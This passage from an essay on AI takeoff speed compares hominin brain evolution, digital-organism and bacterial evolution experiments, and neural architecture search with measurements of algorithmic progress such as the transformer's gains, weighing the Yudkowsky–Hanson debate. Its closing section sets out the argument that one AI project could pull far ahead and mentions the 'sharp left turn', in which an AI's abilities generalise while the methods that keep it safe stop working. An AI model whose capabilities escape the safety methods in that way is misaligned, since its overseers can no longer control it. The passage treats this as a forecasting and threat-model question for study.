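The existing results come from the easy end of that scale, where apes can learn more than they pass on. In Dean and colleagues' study, trained females solved all three stages while their companions mostly failed. Children would have to be tested the same way, alone and with materials as unfamiliar to them as to the apes, because even a button or a dial gives them some help from human culture.

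## Experiments that run selection: digital organisms, bacteria and neural network designs

Some kinds of evolution are fast enough to repeat, unlike the last six million years of human evolution. Researchers can start many identical populations of computer programs, bacteria or neural network designs and let selection act on each. Afterwards they can count the steps that led to a new ability, undo one of them, or restart from an earlier point. None of these populations has evolved anything like general intelligence, but the experiments can still show how much change a sudden advance depends on.

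### Programs that evolve logic

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for computing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could only replicate. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing.

A program got more computing time (called "energy") if it performed logic functions on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction was "nand", which outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Every function therefore had to be built from nands, and the reward for a function doubled with each additional nand it required.

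| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

No single mutation could give the original program even the simplest of these functions. Yet 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations.

The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU brought a reward, and none of them evolved it. They tried more programs than the earlier populations, about 21 million each compared with 12 million. But the shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and a random string of that length would match it about once in 10²⁷ tries. Many other programs would also work, but evidently too few for blind search to find one.

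Removing only one or two of the simpler rewards made much less difference. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), and at least once under each of the 36 combinations tested. Selection needed some useful intermediate steps to produce EQU, but no particular one was essential.

### One changed instruction

In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the whole line of descent to the first program with EQU. It contained 111 steps at which a program differed from its parent, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful.

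The last step changed a single instruction. The program gained EQU, which multiplied its energy by 32, and lost AND, which had multiplied it by 4, so its energy rose about eightfold. But when the researchers blanked out the program's 60 instructions one at a time, they found that EQU depended on 35 of them. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions.

The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Reversing that earlier mutation in the successful program also removed EQU, so the harmful step had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU. This route would have been harder for hominins, because sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations of mutations, and Avida's programs reproduce asexually.

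Nearly all the parts were in place before the last step, but someone who saw only the program's performance might have mistaken that step for a new design. A large gain in ability is therefore poor evidence of a large change in organisation. This supports Yudkowsky's idea that modest changes to an old design can have outsized effects. It also fits Hanson's picture of many small parts that do little without each other.

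Avida is less informative about whether such gains tend to come close together, because the researchers set up closely spaced rewards for progressively harder functions. The rewards multiplied, so a program with all nine functions got about 34 million times as much energy as one with none. Under these conditions, 13 of the 111 steps produced a function that the parent lacked, which looks like a dense sequence. The dispute is over whether hominin evolution offered a similar series of rewards.

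### A new food for bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present.

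After about 31,500 generations, the equivalent of nearly 800,000 years for humans, some bacteria in one population could use a little of the citrate. Within about 1,500 more generations, their descendants were using it well, and the population grew several-fold.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the change through the genomes of 29 samples. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. A mutation copied a stretch of about 3,000 letters of DNA, which put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. The resulting ability to use citrate with oxygen present was very weak. Later mutations strengthened it, partly by adding more copies of the new arrangement.

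The wait might have been long because the crucial mutation was extremely rare, or because it depended on earlier mutations. To find out which, Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, restarted evolution from frozen samples. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, 13 of 270 starting samples gave rise to citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

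Some earlier mutations had therefore made the new ability easier to reach. Three lineages coexisted in the population at the time, and samples from all three could evolve citrate use. The lineage that did so in the original experiment evolved it most readily, in 8 of 37 samples compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use easier to evolve, one before the lineages separated and one after.

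### Preparation, or just a long delay?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged this interpretation in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016). They grew *E. coli* on citrate alone or with a little other food, and isolated 46 citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and refinements followed within 100. They attributed the long wait in Lenski's experiment to its conditions. Members of the group repeated the argument in a 2025 letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, which also cites a 1982 experiment that produced citrate-using bacteria in 14 days.

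Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, largely explained the discrepancy. They put the activated gene into the original strain and into strains from different points in the population's history, then measured whether it helped. It seemed to give the original strain an advantage of about 1%, though the evidence was weak. It would have put the main lineage at a disadvantage of about 5% between roughly generations 10,000 and 20,000. By generation 29,000 it again gave an advantage, of about 2.4%.

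Early on, the mutation also had to compete with others that gave much larger advantages by improving growth on glucose, and their carriers would have crowded out any weak citrate users. A mutation with a 2% advantage could survive long enough for further mutations to build on it only after those gains had become smaller. If citrate is the only food, this competition doesn't matter, because even a very weak ability to use citrate is better than starving.

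So the ability to use citrate did depend on unseen earlier changes, but these were not a steady accumulation of useful parts. For thousands of generations the lineage moved further from that ability, until mutations that helped with something else brought it back within reach.

If something similar happened in hominins, a decisive change in the brain could have been possible long before it spread. It might have spread only after easier improvements ran out, or after a change in diet or group life made its first, weak version an advantage. Either could produce a long delay like the one in the stone tool record.

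The experiment also weakens the argument that human intelligence must have been hard to reach because only one lineage reached it. By 2018 the other eleven populations had not evolved citrate use after more than 60,000 generations, yet under different conditions bacteria evolve it in weeks. A trait can be rare because its first stage seldom gives an advantage, even when the necessary mutations arise easily. The experiment illustrates how a sudden gain can arise, but it isn't an example of an architectural insight, because citrate is only a new source of food.

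### Evolving neural networks inside a frame

Selection can also work directly on the architecture of AI systems. An evolutionary architecture search trains many neural networks with different designs, keeps the ones that learn best, and makes small random changes to their designs.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes AmoebaNet, the first evolved image classifier to beat designs made by people. The search program kept a population of 100 networks. It repeatedly picked 25 at random, trained a mutated copy of the best one and removed the oldest network from the population. It went through 20,000 networks, which took 450 graphics processors about a week. An enlarged version of the best design identified 83.9% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, which was a record at the time.

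However, people had already decided most of what the network would look like. Every candidate was a stack of two kinds of module in a fixed arrangement, and evolution could change only the wiring inside the modules and the choice among eight standard operations. That still allows about 10²⁹ designs, counting equivalent ones separately, but they all belong to the same family. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy when it searched the same set of designs. Random search did worse there, though *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) mentions another case in which random search of a well-chosen set found designs that beat evolved ones. Much of the success of these searches may therefore be due to the people who chose which designs to include.

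Researchers next applied evolution to the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. Its main component, attention, lets the network draw information directly from any earlier part of a text. The Evolved Transformer, from 2019, came from a search over combinations of attention and convolution, an older method that combines neighbouring items. It translated better than a design with attention alone. The search cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own method cost about $1,250 a run and did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

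### Starting from the transformer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave evolution much more freedom. Its search built networks from basic mathematical operations such as addition and multiplication, so it could in principle have assembled attention from scratch. But 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's broke down within five minutes of training, so the researchers had to fill the starting population with copies of the transformer. Avida's populations had the same difficulty when only EQU brought a reward, since selection has nothing to improve without working intermediate designs.

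From that start, the search went through about 25,000 candidates and found a design that needed roughly a quarter of the computation to match a transformer with 500 million parameters, and a third at 1.9 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from two simple changes. One squared the output of a function inside each layer. The other mixed each word's signals with those of the two words before it, just before the attention step. Both changes also worked with other datasets and software, and other teams could easily add them to their own models.

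These count as architectural insights by the definition used here, though small ones. The search also picked up changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some signals by −1.12, and one that generally made performance worse. Evolved programs in Avida also contain useless or harmful changes.

### Language models as designers

Newer systems use language models to propose designs, write the code and interpret the results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, applied one such system, ASI-Arch, to linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and compresses everything the network has read into a memory of fixed size. In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch produced 105 designs that the researchers describe as state of the art. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times as large as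 that of Mamba2, a leading human design.

This result is modest. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same numbers of experiments and successful designs, puts Mamba2's gain over DeltaNet at only 0.34 points, so the best new design gained about one point. People also chose the problem and gave the system about 150 notes from 100 research papers. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that designs in this field differ mainly in what the memory stores, how the network revises it and how it retrieves information. Most new designs by people change only one or two of these, so a search here starts in an area people have already explored well.

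Some systems no longer need people to specify a starting design or a set of allowed designs. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes a system in which a language model builds complete networks from scratch and the system then evolves them. But the language model learned from code and papers that people wrote, so human influence has moved from the rules of the search to the model's training data. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, warn that such models often propose designs from a narrow set of patterns in that data.

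This makes apparent rediscoveries hard to interpret. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) treats an agent's unprompted choice of certain changes as evidence that useful changes to transformers work in many fields, but the agent may have been repeating what it had read.

None of these searches has found a change as large as the transformer. Primer came closest, and its search started from the transformer. AI companies publish little about their best designs, so they may have found something better in private, and the language models that run such searches are improving quickly. But published searches have so far found only modest improvements to designs that people had already developed.

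Large improvements may still remain, because a search that starts from the best known design and makes small changes will mostly find close relatives of that design. A better test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2017, let it run experiments, and see whether it arrived at the transformer. If it did so repeatedly, that would show that searches of this kind can make large architectural discoveries, and their failure to find another would be better evidence that few remain.

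### The goals came from people

Short trials limit what these searches can find. To save computation, So and colleagues trained each candidate for only about 1.1 hours on average, in a network of about 35 million parameters. One of the changes they found, a much wider inner layer, helped greatly at that size but less in larger models. A search can also discard a design that would help only in a large network, and this mistake is harder to notice because nobody tries the design at full size. Mutations with quicker benefits would have crowded out early citrate users in much the same way.

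People also usually fix three parts of an evolutionary search that themselves evolved in nature: how a genome translates into a design, what counts as success, and how candidates reproduce (Hannun, 2021, *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*). Hannun thought this difference might explain why evolutionary methods had contributed little to AI by 2021, and why design guided by people usually worked better. But selection worked in much the same way throughout mammalian evolution, so the difference matters more for the origin of complex life than for the step from ape to human.

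The choice of goal matters for that step too. Tierra is an older world of self-copying programs without Avida's arithmetic problems. In *Evolution in the Multiverse* (2000), Russell Standish reported that Tierra's programs had not grown more complex over time and, if anything, had become simpler. He attributed the growth in complexity that others had seen in Avida largely to the problems people had set. A program that only has to copy itself does well by being short. Something in hominin life must have kept rewarding better thinking, and no experiment so far has reproduced those rewards.

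## The measured record of AI research: how much came from new architectures

Automated searches mostly refine designs that people give them. People have been searching for better designs for much longer, and in 2011 Hanson made three claims about their record. He said that new architectures are mostly rearrangements of old ones, that AI systems lack knowledge more than they lack design, and that most successes come from running old methods on cheaper hardware. The fifteen years of results since then bear on all three claims, although the usual measure of progress doesn't separate architecture from many other factors.

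### What the measure includes

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If this year's model matches last year's with a third of the arithmetic operations, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Researchers infer this progress by estimating how much performance should have improved from extra computation alone, and attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't account for.

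The remainder has many sources besides architecture. A model needs less computation when its training text is cleaner and when its size better matches the amount of text. Another source is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training computation. DistilBERT is a version of BERT with fewer layers, and it needed the original's output to learn from, so hardly any of that thirtyfold gain came from a new design. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that added computation doesn't explain.

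### From early surveys to a sixfold gain each year

A 2013 survey by Katja Grace covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises her finding that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Hernandez and Brown also found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

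The best-known figure for language models is much larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from over 200 models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with the computation needed halving about every eight months. The method assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date, but those with the most computation also tend to have the best methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could inflate the estimate about tenfold.

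A more recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. To find out what computation contributes by itself, they compared models within three families from Meta, whose members differ in size but share the same training recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). At a fixed amount of computation, the best models gained 0.297 points a year. A developer who relied on computation alone would have needed

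*e* to the power of (0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it to make the same gain. Better software, in this broad sense, accounted for a little over half of the total improvement of 0.55 points a year.

The plausible range is 1 to 50, because the three families give different estimates of how much computation helps. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. This assumption matters a great deal, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test it.

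### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one change at a time. The largest change of the period was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, a 1990s design that reads text word by word and carries forward a running memory. The transformer fits Hanson's remark about rearrangements rather well. Researchers had added attention to the older kind of network in 2014, and *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, kept the attention and removed the rest of the older machinery.

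The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and measure how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and swapped its parts one by one for older equivalents. A newer way of keeping signals at a steady size made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) made it 1.67 times as efficient, and a newer way of marking word order 1.44 times. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments are over the course of training, made a difference of less than 5%.

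These factors also overstate what the changes achieved together. Multiplying the separate results for four of the refinements made since 2017 gives a predicted gain of 3.55-fold, but a transformer with all four reversed was only 1.33 times less efficient than the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Parts that developed together suit each other, so replacing a single one exaggerates its importance, a problem biologists also face when they delete one gene at a time.

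At this small scale, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer brought a gain of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the team did not test, the total stayed below 100, leaving most of the 22,000 unexplained.

The team found the missing gains when it compared the designs at different sizes. It trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the transformer's lead widened as computation grew. The refinements made since 2017 showed no such effect. The value of a second change, a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training text, also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any increase in computation for larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as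 the model.

Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, these results give an overall gain of about 3,360-fold. That amount of compute was on trend for notable AI models in 2023 but far below the largest training runs. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Since the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer makes up 72% of the total, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88%. The Chinchilla rule is a training recipe that leaves the network's organisation unchanged, so only the transformer counts as an architectural insight.

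### A lead that grows with computation

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how one invention can look like a decade of steady progress. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Part of the loss, which they put at 1.9, is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. For a model trained with *C* operations, the avoidable part was about

- 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) for an LSTM
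- 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) for a modern transformer.

The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two expressions equal shows that a transformer needs about 4,170 × *C*^0.72 operations to match the loss of an LSTM that uses *C* operations. The transformer's advantage, which is the LSTM's operations divided by its own, is therefore roughly *C*^0.28/4,170. The figures below are approximate because the published exponents are rounded.

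| Operations used by the LSTM | Operations a transformer needs to match it | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 times |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 times |

Every hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by about 3.6, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

Suppose a laboratory starts with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁸ operations and ends with a transformer trained on 10²², and we measure each model by the computation a transformer would need to match it. If the laboratory changes the design first, the new design contributes a factor of 26 and the extra computation a factor of 10,000. If it increases the computation first, the LSTM uses it so poorly that the gain is only a factor of about 760, and the later change of design contributes a factor of 340. The total gain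 is about 260,000 in both cases, but the share credited to insight depends on the order of the changes, so it cannot be determined by measuring the final model.

Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on the baseline and the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers (which use only part of the network for each word) without changing their design. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations throughout, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

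*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version of this, in which capability depends on whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or computation. A sudden leap in algorithms then achieves little until the developer has enough computation to use them. People who test their ideas only on small computers can miss a great insight, just as automated searches can.

These estimates depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the estimate for 2023 applies to models trained with over 10,000 times as much computation. The total gain is estimated at 3,360, but changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter puts it anywhere between 485 and 35,860, and a less favourable calculation gives a range from 17 to over two million. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and very little time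 on large LSTMs, so LSTMs may be better than they look. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain held in all of these tests, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### How much came from better text

Better training data explains much of the progress since the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest came from the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in text made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in recipes, including architecture.

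The two kinds of gain overlapped. Together they improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the period, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

This does not contradict the finding about LSTMs, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Together, the two experiments suggest that one large change of architecture came first and that later changes mattered less than better training text, at least in small models. Patel and Han argue, however, that much of the work on model design made extra computation usable, by keeping very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and was never meant to save computation. Careful filtering may also help small models most, since a large model has room for a lot of mediocre text.

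### What the laboratories report

Neither experiment covers the largest source of recent gains, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems. Developers now use a lot of it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Since late 2024 it has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining computation, though the models also cost more to run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining.

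Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a similar point with figures from inside the industry. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal to use pretraining loss to limit the pace of development. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149.

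Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is better evidence than the outside estimates, because Anthropic knows how much computation it used. But "algorithmic" in this debate normally covers data and reinforcement learning too, so this isn't evidence for new architectures in particular. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if researchers have to test their ideas at scale to learn which ones work.

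In October, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a constant rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational effort. A month later, Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reported that the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help has offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Anthropic does seem to have sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent group found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

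These statements don't give the size of individual improvements. A steady index could come from hundreds of small changes or from a few large ones that developers introduce gradually, much as a series of redesigns could produce a smooth curve of brain size.

### A few large steps or many small ones?

The transformer is the best evidence for large steps. Hanson expected innovations to follow a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and thought the small ones held most of the value. The ablations do show a very uneven distribution. But if the extrapolation to 2023 is roughly right, a single architecture contributed far more than all the refinements Gundlach and colleagues measured, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

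Reasoning models are a second candidate. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before, and they suspect that reasoning models were largely responsible. The evidence for an exact turning point is weak, since the change came some months before the first reasoning model, and the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. It is also debatable whether the switch to reasoning models was architectural. The network stayed much the same, but the system as a whole began to solve problems differently, which helped with mathematics, programming and science at once.

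Even if both count, they came seven years apart. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, describes a similar pattern in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), with an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then another age of research. This looks like an occasional powerful insight followed by years of building on it, and nothing in the public record resembles a dense sequence.

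The work in between consisted largely of small steps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how developers made it practical for models to read long documents. The original form of attention needed too much memory. A 2019 version needed far less but gave worse results, and two later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Together, these small steps made possible uses that the original transformer could not have served. An estimate based on training computation would miss most of the value of these steps.

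The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how surprising a larger jump would be. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace later founded, has looked for cases in which one advance delivered many years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons were one such case, releasing thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier bombs. But these jumps are unusual, even though the researchers looked where they expected to find them. Most technologies improve as the algorithms in Grace's 2013 survey did. A sudden jump in AI is therefore unlikely in any given year, but not necessarily unlikely over several decades.

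### How the debate's predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored those predictions from the published debate that events had already tested. It concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall. Several of its individual verdicts need revising in light of the past three years.

The clearest point in Yudkowsky's favour concerned Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to type human knowledge into a computer as millions of logical statements. Hanson had called it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance, and nothing since 2023 has made Cyc look more promising. But of Lenat's ideas that AI systems mainly lacked knowledge and that people would have to enter it by hand, only the second has clearly failed. Language models learn an enormous amount of human knowledge from text, and Patel and Han's results show how much the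 choice of text matters.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the importance of such content, because in 2017 it surpassed all human players after learning Go entirely from games against itself. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that could do this. The evidence later favored Hanson slightly, because the most general systems, such as GPT-4, learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning has since shifted it partway back towards Yudkowsky. A model can now improve by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, although it is still trained on human text first.

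The scorecard rated Hanson as decisively more accurate than Yudkowsky on computation. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. He expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, but the next decade of progress relied on enormous increases in computation. The scorecard's judgment now looks too simple. If Kaplan is right, algorithms have recently contributed more than computation has. But those gains came in systems that use vastly more computation than any computer of 2008 could supply, and the transformer's largest gains appear only at that scale. Hanson's claim that successes come from running old methods on better hardware fits AlexNet well, but it is a poor description of reasoning models.

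The scorecard also attributed AI progress to many small improvements, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor in a hundred little ways. One objection is that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of makeshift solutions that later versions do without, so a list of its changes exaggerates how many were necessary. Gundlach and colleagues' work strengthens this objection, because most of the refinements they tested added little to the transformer.

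Hanson's best prediction was that AI designs would converge, and that an improvement to one system would then help the others. Yudkowsky, looking at the incompatible projects of 2008, expected an improvement to help only the project where it was made. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and within a few years nearly everyone was using it, for images and speech as well as text. The most powerful architectural insight in the record therefore gave its inventors no lasting lead. By late 2025 the ten best models, from several companies, were within 0.2 points of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, a gap equal to about four months of progress.

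Laboratories have since become much more secretive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its methods would work in its rivals' systems, as Hanson predicted, and that its rivals do not yet have them.

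## Whether the evolutionary evidence carries over to AI research

Even a complete history of the hominin brain would be evidence about AI only if AI research works like natural selection in the ways that matter. Written out in full, the argument from evolution runs as follows:

1. In a small fraction of the time that brains have existed, hominins went from roughly a chimpanzee's abilities to ours.
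2. They did so through several powerful changes in how the brain works, which followed one another quickly.
3. AI research resembles hominin evolution in whatever made those changes possible and brought them close together.
4. AI research will therefore come upon a similar run of powerful changes.
5. A project that finds them first can keep them from its rivals for long enough to build on them.
6. One project may therefore pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

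Evidence from fossils, brains, genes and behaviour bears on the first two premises. Many people who use the argument need only a weaker claim than the second premise, because they point to how fast and how far hominins rose and leave the cause open. That makes the third premise harder to assess, since nobody can check whether AI research shares a cause that hasn't been specified.

The third premise is also vague about what in AI corresponds to natural selection. People have used at least three counterparts, and each implies a different kind of jump.

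| Pairing | What a sudden jump in AI would be |
|---|---|
| Natural selection with researchers | A new design or training method that makes all later models much better |
| Natural selection with the training of one model | A network that starts to learn or reason for itself during training, and soon improves faster than training could improve it |
| One animal's lifetime of learning with the training of one model | A new way for what one model has learned to reach the next |

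Yudkowsky relies mainly on the first pairing. His colleague Nate Soares used something like the second in 2022 to argue for a "sharp left turn", a point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. The third comes from a critic of that idea.

### Is a short step for selection a short step for engineers?

Natural selection is a poor designer because it cannot plan. A freely turning wheel is very efficient, but half-built versions are useless, so wheels have evolved only a handful of times. One is in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes fuel for cells. Engineers can picture the whole wheel and correct the design before building it. Improvements also spread slowly under natural selection. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a car industry in which every 2% improvement to an engine took a thousand generations to spread, and had only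 a 4% chance of spreading at all.

He infers that each stage on the way to human intelligence should be easier for engineers to reach than it was for natural selection.

Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took about 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.7 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If engineers divided their time in the same proportion, the second step would take about twelve weeks.

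Yudkowsky acknowledges the objection that one curve can lie below another and still have a different shape. If engineers had taken eighty years on the first step and ninety on the second, they would have been faster than natural selection by a factor of 7.5 million on the first and about 19,000 on the second. This meets his requirement that they be faster throughout, yet the last step would still have taken them longer.

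He replies that this is possible but unlikely, because nothing we have observed suggests that the engineers' advantage would shrink 400-fold at exactly this point. Engineers who had built a *Homo erectus* would already have built a cortex, a cerebellum and a system for recognising objects, and would need only the small addition that he thinks separates humans from other apes.

Stronger selection on brains could explain some of that factor of 400. If selection was 400 times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before, the two steps took roughly equal amounts of selection, and ninety years would not be surprising. Yudkowsky considers even a thousandfold increase, and thinks hominin competition did shift heavily towards brains. But early animals bred much faster than hominins, so they had many more generations per million years, which weakens this explanation.

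The claim that engineers find everything easier than natural selection did also has exceptions. Life reproduced itself from the start, but as Yudkowsky noted, engineers had not built a machine that fully reproduces itself. Complex cells and multicellular bodies, on the other hand, each took about a billion years to evolve, and engineers have had no comparable trouble building complex things out of complex parts. Selection also had many tries. One estimate Yudkowsky cites is that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans appeared. Engineers may have little advantage on problems that need an enormous number of trials more than they need foresight.

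The larger difficulty is that AI never passed through a stage like *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky allowed for this in a footnote. If someone from the future told him that the second step had taken as long as the first, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Something similar has happened with language models, which began with language, a late development in human evolution, and could write a passable sonnet before any robot could reliably clear a table. There is no date on which AI reached the first milestone, so nobody can measure the time to the second.

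The evolutionary evidence supports only the modest conclusion that the step from ape to human probably didn't require anything engineers could never find. The step was short even though natural selection is a very poor designer.

### A change in what selection rewarded

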